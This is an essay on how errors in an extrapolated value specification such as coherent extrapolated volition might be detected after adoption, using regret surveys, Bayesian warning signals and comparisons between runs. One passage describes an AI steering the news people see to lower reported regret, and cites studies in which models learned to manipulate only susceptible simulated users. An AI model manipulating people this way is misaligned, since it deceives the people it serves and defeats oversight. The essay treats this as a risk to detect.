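# Detecting errors in an extrapolated value specification after adoption

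## What an extrapolated value specification is and how it could be wrong

An extrapolated value specification is a goal for an AI system defined by what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, rather than by what they ask for now. A stated rule, called the extrapolation procedure, uses facts about actual people to determine what they would want under those better conditions, and the AI acts on the result. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. Nobody has built such a system. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, recommends CEV only for a very advanced AI whose builders are already extremely confident that they can aim it at a complicated target. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that helps people flourish, treats CEV as a precursor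 but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint.

Extrapolation is attractive because the people who choose an AI's goal may be mistaken about what is good, and would not want their mistakes built in forever. But the feature that protects against their mistakes also makes mistakes in the specification hard to see. If an AI that simply follows orders brings the wrong thing, its owner complains and the error is obvious. If an AI does what its owner would want after fifty more years of growing up, the same complaint might mean that something has gone wrong, or only that the owner does not yet want what they would want after those fifty years.

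### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) introduces extrapolation with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks a friend for it, but the friend knows the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he asks for box A.

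He describes what goes wrong in several ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen B. Fred wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "box A" was only his guess about which one that was. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B. With boxes, all these descriptions give the same answer, so nobody has to decide which is the real definition. In harder cases they give different answers. For example, a person may stay content with a choice that he would have rejected had he known more, because he never finds out.

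In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is how Fred's volition would have someone program one. To answer it, Fred would need not just one extra fact but years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different courses of learning would lead him to write different programs. In the box case, someone can check the answer by opening the box, but there is no comparable check here.

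Someone has to write down a procedure, and calling it an extrapolation procedure does not make it one. The same label could be given to a procedure Yudkowsky imagines, which models Fred being replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

### What CEV asks for

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extrapolates the wishes of all humanity together. It is defined as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. The AI is to act where the extrapolation converges and where people's wishes support rather than interfere with one another.

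The diamond case illustrates "knew more". "Thought faster" covers someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks but who, given another week to think, would see and prefer a simpler way. Yudkowsky illustrates "the people we wished we were" with Fred, who decides to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so the plan is not part of his volition. "Grown up farther together" means that the procedure models people influencing one another rather than each person deciding alone. The definition also applies to itself. The procedure should draw only on desires that people would want it to draw on, and it may rewrite or replace itself if they would want that.

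Arbital gives a shorter list for a single person: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, more self-knowledge, and some added self-control. It leaves out growing up together. Yudkowsky wrote both lists, but applying them to the same person might produce different results.

Anyone running such a procedure has to decide much that the slogan leaves open, starting with whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would begin with the humans alive today and let their extrapolated wishes settle whether to include chimpanzees. Even among humans, infants are a hard case, because a procedure that works only from a six-month-old's own mind may find no wish to become an adult.

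The result of an extrapolation can also depend on what information people get and in what order. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls an example from his earlier work in which nobody can compare all her possible first kisses by experiencing them in turn, because after one of them the rest are no longer first kisses. Yudkowsky describes a similar difficulty with wisdom. Asking what Fred would mean by "wiser" if he were already wiser is circular. One can ask what he would mean by it if he knew more and thought faster, put the question to that improved Fred, and repeat, but whoever designs the procedure must then choose a starting point, a sequence, and a stopping point. Yudkowsky warns that a person extrapolated far enough may be too powerful and alien for the present person to understand.

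The choice of how to combine different people's preferences may be the most dangerous one. CEV weighs preferences by strength and clarity rather than by simple majority vote, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. This weighing needs rules, and Arbital describes how badly a fair-looking rule can fail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "parliament" that bargains over decisions. If bargaining breaks down, the fallback is to give each party a random chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a problem that arises if 1% of people sincerely want a hell for everyone else and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If every other dictator would deliver heaven, worth 1, the fallback is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person. That is slightly worse than nothing, so the 99% would do better to give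 up every resource in return for being left alone. Yudkowsky accepted the point and added that anyone who would not reliably notice it, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Yudkowsky also offers some rough measures of how an extrapolation behaves, which he calls ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the best anyone can say is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you won't want the banana if you get it but will complain indignantly if you don't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the wish became obvious in retrospect. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

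Spread, muddle and distance do not measure error. If the potted plant's leaves always wave westward, the plant procedure has no spread and no muddle. Its distance from Fred is enormous, but so is the distance between the hunter-gatherer and a properly educated Fred who can write software.

### Four kinds of error

If Fred ends up with the wrong box, the software may have executed the procedure incorrectly, for example by failing to add the diamond's location to his beliefs. In a real system, a bad approximation is more likely. Yudkowsky worries, for instance, that forbidding an AI to simulate people in enough detail to make the simulations conscious might introduce systematic biases.

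The AI could also have had wrong data about people. It may have concluded that Fred wanted the diamond, when he wanted box A itself because his mother made it. An AI that infers values from behaviour can easily make this kind of mistake. Spizzirri (2026) observes in *The Specification Trap* that a person who picks one option over another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to steer the AI, and the recorded choice is identical in every case. Spizzirri thinks no amount of behavioural data would solve this. Yudkowsky's AI might have more evidence, since he allows for a complete readout of the person's brain state.

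An idealization is wrong when it specifies the wrong conditions for the extrapolation, such as extrapolating Fred in the padded cell or carrying him two centuries too far. This can happen even when the software and the data are both perfect. Yudkowsky says such a procedure "works as designed, but not as planned".

Finally, a correct verdict can be applied wrongly to cases. In Spizzirri's example, an AI's builders want it to be transparent, by which they initially mean that it explains its reasoning clearly. Later the AI becomes able to produce clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect its internal processing. "Transparency" now has two possible meanings, and the builders never chose between them.

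*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) instead distinguishes a normative problem (what the target should be), an epistemic problem (what people want and what actions will lead to) and a dynamic problem (the target changes over time). The normative problem corresponds to wrong idealization, and the epistemic problem includes wrong data. The dynamic problem is better understood as a way for a sound specification to become wrong, since data about Fred that was accurate last year may be false now.

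Großmann also warns that a bad result may be an accident and doesn't by itself show that the specification is wrong. If an AI had invented the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2000, its action might have fitted everyone's intentions and knowledge at the time, whatever harm Transformers did later. A faulty specification may also do no harm for years.

### Wrong by what standard?

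A verdict can be wrong only if there is a right answer. Some hold that the extrapolation procedure defines that answer. Arbital takes roughly this view, saying that the question "what is right?", insofar as it means anything, is about what an idealized version of the speaker would want. A critical paper, *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), describes CEV as "volitional all the way down" because its criterion of correctness is still what humanity would want.

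If so, the procedure cannot get values wrong when run perfectly on true data. But a real AI runs an approximation on imperfect data, so its output can differ from what the procedure would yield, and the AI can misapply even a correct output. The idealized procedure could also fail by its own definition, because CEV requires that people, once extrapolated, would endorse this way of extrapolating them, and they might not.

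Alternatively, the procedure only estimates something that exists independently of it, such as what is good for people. Then all four kinds of error are possible, and a flawless run can still give a false answer. Yudkowsky moves between these two views. He is willing to call the reply he would give after enough growth "the right answer", but he also asks what happens if the procedure works as designed and harms people, and he allows that the extrapolation of humankind might "turn out to be wrong". Those worries make most sense if there is a standard independent of the procedure.

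The choice affects what counts as evidence. Someone who thinks the procedure defines the answer should treat moral outrage at an outcome as at most a hint that the procedure was run incorrectly or that extrapolated people would disown it, while someone who thinks it estimates the answer can also count the outrage directly against the idealization. There may also be no single answer to define or estimate. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, names circularity and indeterminacy among the problems with idealized values and doubts that they can supply a privileged and authoritative standard without strong empirical assumptions. If several equally defensible idealizations disagree, a verdict is clearly wrong only when none of them would give it.

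The usual reason for idealizing desires is that actual desires can be misguided when people lack information or experience. Sobel mentions a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, and a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tried it. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch argued that people who think desires *make* things good cannot easily use this reason. He compares idealizing to charging a watch's battery. We charge it because the time does not depend on the watch, and a charged watch tracks the time better. If the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with a dying battery would be just as accurate. Similarly, idealizing desires makes sense if there is an independent truth about value for them to track, but Enoch thinks it otherwise looks ad hoc. He also argues that idealizing is not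 justified just because it gives more plausible answers about what is good, since many theories could give the same answers. He allows that idealizing is easier to defend for someone who openly proposes to revise our ordinary notion of value.

Sobel replies by comparing idealization to a taste test. A careful tester has people cleanse their palates between ice creams and varies the order, so that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil whichever flavour comes first. She wants each preference to respond to what the ice cream is actually like, and she needs no view about which flavour should win. Sobel argues that information does the same for desires generally, because a desire formed on a false picture is for the option as imagined, not as it is. The idealization therefore has an independent fact to get right, but that fact is about what an option would be like to live through, not about its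 value. Enoch was not persuaded by this reply, as he explains in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply seems strong for the "knew more" part of CEV but weaker for the rest. Reducing Fred's hatred of Steve, or giving him decades of growing up among other people, changes Fred as well as improving his view of the options, and nobody can work out from an accurate forecast how much hatred to remove. Sobel is defending a theory of individual well-being, not CEV, but his argument still lets even those who think the procedure defines the right answer ask whether it in fact gave people an accurate picture of their options.

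### Why there is no answer key

Software testers have a milder version of this problem. A test runs a program on an input and checks whether the output is correct, and the part of the test that does the checking is called the *test oracle*. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that recognises leap years. For 1900 it should return "false", because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A tester who knows this rule can catch a program that returns "true". The *oracle problem* is that for most real programs nobody knows the correct outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

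Testers make do with partial checks. They can state a condition that every correct output must meet, such as that any year the program reports as a leap year is divisible by 4. They can also run the program twice and see whether the answers agree, or compare it with another program written for the same job. These checks do find bugs, but a program that wrongly calls 1900 a leap year passes the divisibility check and will make the same mistake on the second run. Mughal and Bilal also note that an oracle based on the existing code catches later changes but misses bugs already present. Testing an extrapolated value specification only against its own earlier verdicts would likewise miss errors already in those verdicts.

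Someone can at least look up the leap-year rule. But even for ordinary software, *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single true oracle, because engineers and users may disagree about what behaviour is correct. Extrapolating values starts from that kind of disagreement. A team that already knew the right answers would not need the procedure, because it could give them to the AI directly. Some parts of the procedure are easier to check than its verdicts. *Position* notes that extrapolation presupposes accuracy and competence, which people can already check against external facts.

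### What a warning signal is worth

Without an answer key, the evidence has to be indirect. A *warning signal* is an observation that is more likely if the specification is wrong than if it is sound. A *false alarm* is a warning signal from a sound specification, and a *missed error* is a fault that gives no signal. The strength of a signal is its *likelihood ratio*: the probability of seeing it if the specification is wrong, divided by the probability of seeing it if the specification is sound. By Bayes' rule,

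odds of error after the signal = odds of error before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose that a specification has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that some signal appears in 60% of faulty cases and 30% of sound ones. The signal is twice as likely in a faulty case, so seeing it moves the odds of error from 1:9 to 2:9, and the chance of error rises from 10% to about 18%. The rise is small because most alarms come from sound specifications. Out of 1,000 such specifications, the signal appears in 60 of the 100 faulty ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only 60 of the 330 alarms are real. If the signal appeared in 3% of sound cases instead, it would be 20 times as likely in a faulty case, and seeing it would raise the chance of error to about 69%. When faults are rare, cutting false alarms therefore increases the value of an alarm far more than catching a few more errors does.

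The absence of a signal is only weak evidence that the specification is correct, lowering the chance of error from 10% to about 6%. The remaining chance of error also depends heavily on where the specification came from. According to Arbital, if a project needed a dozen tries at defining CEV, the attempt that passed would probably be the first with only hidden flaws, rather than the first with none. The same arithmetic supports this. If the failures show that the team's method produces faulty specifications 90% of the time, a specification that gives no signal still has about an 84% chance of being faulty. All these rates are invented, because nobody can measure them for a kind of system that does not exist.

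### What changes on adoption

*Adoption* is when the specification starts to guide what the AI does in the world. Before adoption, people can examine the procedure, the data and the forecast outcome. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at that outcome and return only "proceed" or "stop". After adoption, people can compare real consequences with the forecasts.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with the obvious plan of starting gently and watching the results. Its model has a finite number *N* of possible states of the world, which humans do not value equally and none of which they score as perfect. Training guarantees that the AI's scores differ from the human ones in at most a fraction β of states. A set of AI scores is catastrophic if it drives human value to its minimum as the AI's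 optimizing power grows without limit. The paper proves that the guarantee allows a catastrophic set of scores exactly when β ≥ 1/*N*, which means whenever it allows even one wrong score.

The paper's example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Humans give 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. The AI gives the same scores except for the crash, which it scores at 1. In one of the paper's models of optimization, each state's probability is proportional to *e* raised to *k* times the AI's score, where *k* is optimizing power. If all four states start out equally likely, the crash has a probability of 25% and the average human value is 0.50. At *k* = 1, the crash probability rises to 31% and the average value falls to 0.49. At *k* = 10, they are 70% and 0.26, and at *k* = 50 the crash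 probability is 99%. The theorem shows only that such a scoring can get through, not that it is likely to. But an observer who tracked average human value would have seen a loss of about 0.01 at *k* = 1.

Some of the loss may be permanent by the time it is obvious. Yudkowsky notes that rules built into the structure of such a system are often harder to remove than to add. His example is a procedure that gives each person their own extrapolated wish. A collective procedure could later change itself into this individual one, but the individual one could not change back, and any mistake in its rules for how people's wishes interact would last forever. Spizzirri sees the danger in what he calls closure, the moment when a specification stops updating from the process it governs. Closure need not happen at adoption, so a warning that comes after adoption but before closure can still have an effect.

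Adoption also affects the people whose reports could reveal an error. Großmann describes how an AI in wide use may shift the preferences and values by which people judge it. People who live under a specification for twenty years may come to accept what they would once have refused. This could be the moral growth that the procedure predicted or the result of the AI's influence, and in both cases they would report that they were satisfied.

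## Regret among the people affected

If Fred gets box A and finds it empty, he will wish he had got box B. People living under an extrapolated value specification could likewise come to wish that the AI had acted differently, and they can answer questions, unlike the extrapolated people in the AI's model.

In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace describes "all-in regret" as a preference, much like an intention, that some past event had gone differently. A woman who misses her old friends after moving to another city has all-in regret about the move only if she would undo it if she could. Wallace applies the idea to circumstances as well as to a person's own decisions, so people can have this kind of regret about what an AI did on their behalf.

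Regret can also be short-lived. If Fred asks for box A and receives box B, he will be angry until he opens it. Reflective regret, which persists after a person has learned the facts and thought them over, is better evidence than a first reaction. Yudkowsky treats a similar kind of informed disagreement as decisive between friends. If Fred still disagrees after hearing the argument, a helpful friend should give way, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of running one another's lives. Yudkowsky thinks an AI needs different precautions.

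### Predicted and reported regret

Yudkowsky wants CEV to act on regret before anyone feels it. In his proposal, the AI's rules change if people scream, and "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". For example, if the AI forecasts that people will one day look back on some ordinary practice with the horror most now feel about slavery, it should begin to change the rules today.

He also proposed giving forecast objections more weight than forecast requests. An 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow, is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the same essay, he changed this asymmetry from a starting rule to something a finished society might adopt.

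Yudkowsky counts predicted regret as an escape hatch built into CEV, but the predictions come from the same model of people that may be wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that everyone will be content, there will be no warning. People's reports after adoption are new evidence because they can contradict the model.

For example, suppose the AI forecasts that 5% of people will regret a rule five years after it takes effect. A survey of 400 people should then find about 20 who regret it, and chance would rarely push the number above 30. If the survey finds 60, the AI has wrong data about people or a wrong account of how they change. The extrapolation uses the same data and much of the same account, so its verdicts become doubtful too.

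If the survey finds 20, the AI has passed an easy test, because it only had to forecast what actual people say after five years. The extrapolation concerns what they would want after changes they may never go through. The AI might also forecast correctly that 30% of people will regret a rule, and impose it anyway because their extrapolated selves would approve. That regret may still be a sign that the idealization is wrong. One way to investigate is to track how regret changes as people learn more. Someone who has studied the relevant facts for a year is slightly more like the person the procedure describes. If objections increase with study, it becomes harder to believe that they would vanish at the end of the extrapolation.

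People are unreliable judges of what they will regret, which limits the simpler method of asking them before adoption. *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) reports four studies of near misses. In one, students arranged household products by price in two orders and bet on the order they trusted more. Some then imagined learning that the order they had rejected was the right one, while others actually received that news. In the other three, subway riders predicted how they would feel, or reported how they felt, about missing a train narrowly or by a wide margin. People overestimated how much more regret a near miss would cause than a clear miss, apparently because they are better at avoiding self-blame than they realize.

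Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, noticed that the losing students in the earlier game had received a consolation prize, which might have made a loss feel like a small win. They ran a similar game without one. Students who narrowly lost a $10 prize marked their regret at an average of 145.5 on a 225-millimetre line, while those who only imagined this loss marked 104.4. In a card game immediately afterwards, 78% of the real losers declined an extra gamble, compared with 33% of those who had imagined losing. This study found that people underestimate regret. However, the analysis left out 12 of the 30 narrow losers because they doubted that the games were genuine, and those 12 reported less regret. With them included, the average falls to about 125.

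Sevdalis and Harvey (2007), in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, found that people overpredicted their regret after a failed negotiation and slightly underpredicted it after getting unexpectedly high marks. All these experiments involved small stakes and short periods, and they don't show a constant error that a designer could subtract from people's forecasts. An AI might forecast people's regret better than they can themselves, but testing this would require recording its forecasts and comparing them with people's later reports.

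### Asking people what they regret

Medical researchers already measure regret after important decisions. Many use the Decision Regret Scale, which asks patients to rate statements such as "I regret the choice that was made" and "The choice did me a lot of harm", and gives a score from 0 to 100. In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, the average score was 11.7, and 43% of patients reported no regret. In *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a survey of 1,373 Canadians, the average was 28.8, and 84% reported at least some regret. The second survey asked about each person's most difficult decision.

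A regret score means little without a comparison group facing similar decisions in similar circumstances, so the difference does not show that the pain patients' doctors gave worse advice. If 30% of people regret how an AI reorganized medical care, that could be a bad result or a better one than any health system has achieved. An overall average can also hide very bad results for a small group, so researchers have to report each group's results separately and sample small groups heavily.

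The timing of a survey also affects the answers. A survey in the first month will pick up complaints from people who dislike change, and one after twenty years will miss people who have got used to a bad outcome. Questioning the same people repeatedly is more useful. If their regret disappears soon after they learn why the AI acted, the early complaints were probably false alarms. If it fades over ten years in which they learn nothing new, they may have changed their minds for good reasons or simply grown used to the outcome.

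To regret an AI's decision on reflection, people need to know what the AI did, what it expected to happen and what else it could have done. Someone who knows only that the AI closed her town's hospital cannot tell whether she would still object if she knew why. But giving people this information for a regret survey conflicts with one of Yudkowsky's guesses, that a CEV would hurt people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning. He wants people to develop their own philosophies instead of consulting their extrapolated selves. The AI could perhaps explain the expected consequences without giving its moral reasoning, but if people read only the AI's explanation, the AI decides which facts their considered opinions rest on.

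People also need to know what they are comparing their lives with. In the experiments in *The One That Got Away*, participants were more likely to feel regret when they did not see how a rejected option would have turned out. They tended to overestimate how good the option they had almost chosen would have been. Under a specification that covers the whole world, nobody sees how things would have gone without it, so people may regret losing an alternative that was never available.

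If a rule can work locally, introducing it in some regions before others would let a survey compare people who live under it with people who don't. The clearest sign of an error would be that people under the rule regret it while people elsewhere are glad to be without it. If both groups prefer what they have, their answers may reflect only attachment to what they are used to.

Finally, present opinions need comparing with opinions from before adoption, which people remember poorly. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) demonstrated this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* with a trick questionnaire. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When the person turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed a version with some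 statements reversed. A person who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

The experimenters then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which the experimenters had reversed. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Independent raters, who did not know the original answers, judged that 53% had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. Participants noticed reversals of more extreme answers more often, but they still missed nearly a third of those that went from one end of the scale to the other.

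In experiments on choice blindness, researchers changed a record of what people had said, and many people did not notice. People can defend an opinion fluently within minutes of stating the opposite, so a satisfied person's good explanation for her satisfaction adds little evidence. The experiments do not show that people would fail to notice if an AI reversed their living conditions, because the researchers changed only the record. Anyone comparing old and new opinions should ask for the new one before showing the old one. The AI must also be unable to alter the old records, since many people would not notice the change.

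### When people are content with a mistake

*"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) examines when future approval justifies a present choice. It uses the case of a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child. She can foresee that she will love the child and be glad she had it, but it does not follow that she should have one now. Future approval would always justify the choice if this principle were true: you should now have any reasonable preference that you reasonably expect to have later, when you will be no worse informed and no worse at judging.

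Harman thinks a similar principle may hold for beliefs, which always aim at the truth. But which preferences are reasonable can depend on whom a person loves. At thirty-four the mother may know that waiting would have made her life much better and still not wish her child away. Nobody has deceived her, and her preference is reasonable. At fourteen she did not yet love this child, so she did not have the same reason to prefer the life she got.

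If she had waited, she would have had a different child, Tommy, and been glad of that. Asking which choice would make her *more* glad doesn't settle the matter either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. But if Mary has the fifth child, she will be passionately glad she did, while if she doesn't, she will feel only a milder satisfaction at having been prudent. An AI that aimed at the most enthusiastic approval would wrongly favor having the fifth child.

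In Harman's other main example, parents decline a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and later love the adult whose character deafness has shaped. Harman thinks the implant would have been better for the child, which many advocates for deaf people dispute. Her criticism of the inference doesn't depend on that claim, though. Being glad of how someone turned out doesn't show that the same choice would be right for the next baby.

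Wallace thinks that loving a child commits a parent to affirming whatever was necessary for the child to exist. This may include terrible historical events, because without them the child's ancestors might never have met. After a specification has shaped the world for two generations, most people alive may owe their existence to details of how it operated. If Wallace is right, loving one another could commit them to affirming even the specification's worst decisions.

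Harman's account leaves more room for regret. She notes that a parent can love a child and still wish the child had not gone through a terrible ordeal, even one that changed the child's character. According to Wallace's book *The View from Here*, people can be unable to regret an action and still believe that it was unjustified at the time. On either account, a survey should therefore ask whether the AI's decision was right given what it knew, and separately whether people wish it had acted otherwise. This avoids part of the problem, because people who don't wish the AI had acted otherwise may still identify an error in its decision.

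Attachment to particular people differs from an *adaptive preference*, which Jon Elster illustrates with the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in rural India who did not consider themselves malnourished until a government programme reached their village. In such cases, better information or a real alternative can reveal the mistake. The fox may want the grapes again once they are within reach, but offering the mother a different past will not make her want to lose her child. Researchers can therefore check for adaptive preferences by giving some survey respondents a real opportunity to leave an arrangement they say they like.

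That check is unavailable for irreversible changes, where errors do the most harm. People tend to accept outcomes more readily when they cannot change them, so they may be satisfied with a change because it is irreversible.

A change can also be so deep that neither the people who have undergone it nor those who haven't can compare the two lives fairly. The philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. All her friends who have become vampires recommend it, but they now have a vampire's tastes, and she cannot know what that life is like without joining them. Similarly, if an AI extensively alters human minds and everyone approves afterwards, they may approve because they have lost the values by which they would have objected. Unaltered people who object are judging a life they have not experienced.

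All this makes contentment weak evidence that a specification is sound. Suppose people are broadly content after thirty years under 95% of sound specifications and 80% of faulty ones. If the chance of error was 10% beforehand, contentment lowers it only to about 8.6%. Widespread regret raises it to about 31%, because regret is four times as likely under a faulty specification. The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever most people would be content either way.

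### When people regret a sound decision

Regret is therefore better evidence than contentment, but it can have causes other than error, such as bad luck. A treatment might greatly improve the lives of 95% of patients and make 5% worse off, with no way to tell in advance who will be harmed. If a million people take it, 50,000 may wish they hadn't, and they may be right, but the decision to offer it could still have been sound. Those harmed should be asked what they would have chosen before anyone knew the outcome, although hindsight may make the harm seem more predictable than it was. If the AI forecast 5% and the survey finds 5%, their regret is no sign of a forecasting error, but a finding of 15% would need another explanation.

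People may also regret losing an unfair advantage. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would have been horrified that the federal government had forced every state to treat black people as people. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A slaveholder could understand abolition, think about it for years and still want his slaves back. Even after such reflection, his regret would not be evidence that abolition was a mistake.

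Yudkowsky concludes that something about any sufficiently good future will horrify people today, just as it would have horrified Americans of 1800. If so, horror alone is not a warning sign, because it is just as likely when the specification is sound as when it is faulty. What people object to, and who objects, can still be informative. If people who gained power under the new rules object, lost privilege cannot be the reason. An objection shared by those who gained and those who lost is harder to dismiss than one made only by those who lost.

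This sorting is risky because people in power can dismiss almost any complaint as resentment. The person complaining may have lost an unfair privilege, or she may have lost something she was entitled to, such as her home. Deciding which she lost takes the kind of moral judgment that the specification may have got wrong. The survey should therefore report all the regret, along with what each group lost, before anyone discounts any of it.

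Even reasonable regret may not show that anything about a choice was bad. Harman asks whether someone could reasonably regret a choice that was right and that turned out better in every way she should care about. Love can make it reasonable to prefer a worse outcome, so perhaps an aversion could make it reasonable to wish that a better one hadn't happened. Harman considers a person who accepts torture to save her child, but doubts that the person could reasonably regret it, and leaves the question open. If no aversion can have this effect, reasonable regret is always a sign that something about the choice was bad, but it would still be hard to tell from a survey which regret is reasonable.

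### When the AI influences the answers

An AI in charge of much of the world can reduce regret without improving anyone's life. Suppose it can either correct the faults people complain about, after which 10% of people will still regret its rule, or leave the faults alone and choose what news people see, after which only 4% will. If the AI selects the option with the lowest predicted regret, it will control the news, and an honest survey will then confirm its forecast of 4%.

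An AI following CEV would not necessarily manipulate people into approving of the outcome, because the people it extrapolates might object to being manipulated. But Yudkowsky saw a related difficulty. CEV looks ahead to what people will value, and its own output is one of the main influences on those values. He had not worked out how to order the calculation so that it did not loop forever. Even if the calculation does settle, it might settle on a future whose inhabitants approve of it because the AI made them that way.

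Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their models, the AI's actions can change the preferences by which people evaluate it. They compared eight possible objectives for such an AI, some giving priority to people's initial preferences and others to later ones. Every objective either allowed influence that people would not want or made the AI too cautious. For instance, using only the preferences people had before adoption would block manipulation but would hold people to views they had outgrown.

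Experiments with language models suggest that manipulation could be hard to detect from average results. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users, and some models learned to manipulate them. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. This evidence is limited because the users were simulated and the training rewarded approval directly, which CEV does not do. Still, an investigator who interviewed 50 people at random would have about a 36% chance of meeting nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

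Investigators could look for influence by randomly assigning how much contact people have with the AI. If heavy users are more satisfied than light users whose lives are otherwise similar, the AI may have affected their judgment. The assignment has to be random because satisfied people may choose to use the AI more. However, a specification that governs everyone's laws, schools and economy influences even the lightest users. Opinions recorded before adoption avoid this problem, but they go out of date.

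It may help to tell people how the AI changed their opinions and then ask whether they still hold those opinions. A man who learns that he came to support a policy because the AI showed him accurate statistics will probably be untroubled. If he learns that it hid every unfavourable report, he may reconsider, though the choice-blindness experiment suggests he might defend whatever opinion he now holds. A change of mind would mean that his earlier satisfaction was weak evidence that the specification was correct, but if he keeps his opinion, the AI's influence may still be the reason.

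### People who cannot answer

Surveys may understate regret about the worst errors because the people killed cannot respond. Suppose a mistake affects 1,000 people and kills 100 of them, and 45 of the 900 survivors (5%) say they regret what the AI did. If the dead would have objected too, the true figure is 145 out of 1,000 (14.5%), almost three times the rate in the survey. Investigators can count deaths and examine what the dead wrote or said beforehand, but they cannot learn what those people would have thought after seeing the consequences.

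People who were never born leave no record. If the fourteen-year-old has a child now, nobody misses Tommy, who is never born. If an AI's policies prevented a billion births, a regret survey would include none of the people who might have lived, and the people born instead would probably be glad they exist. The survey can only record what living people think about the population they have, so it cannot help answer the separate moral question of whether preventing a birth wrongs anyone.

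Infants can be asked later whether they regret the outcome, but by then the specification may have decided who they are. Yudkowsky fears that if a procedure finds no wish to grow up in an infant, it might turn the infant into something other than a human adult. The resulting beings might be perfectly content, so the regret would show up only if somebody asked their parents, who would be bereft.

Relatives are the obvious substitutes for people who have lost the ability to answer, such as some people with Alzheimer's disease, but they can easily end up reporting their own regret instead of the patient's. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* found 13 studies that gave relatives the Decision Regret Scale, although researchers had validated it only for patients. One adapted version asked relatives to rate the statement "I wish she would have chosen a different surgeon to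 perform her surgery". A relative could agree with this even if the patient was happy with her surgeon. It would be better to ask relatives what the patient would say and what evidence they have for that answer, such as something she wrote while she was well.

Animals raise a further problem because regret requires comparing what happened with what might have happened. It is unclear how many animals can do this, and none can answer survey questions. Observers can watch for illness and distress, or give a chimpanzee free access to two enclosures and see where it spends its time. Such tests can detect suffering or a preference between available options, but not whether the animal would endorse how an AI has arranged its life or would prefer an option that nobody thought to offer.

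## Disagreement between extrapolation runs

A team can also look for errors without questioning anyone, by running the extrapolation procedure several times and comparing the verdicts. The team keeps the facts about actual people the same in every run and changes only the parameters that the designers had to choose, such as how far to extrapolate or whose wishes to count. If the verdict changes, it depends partly on the designers' choices.

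Disagreement between runs differs from disagreement between the extrapolated people within a run. If one run finds that 80% of these people support a policy and 20% don't, that split is a single result. Other runs agree with it if they also find about 80% support.

### An example with eight runs

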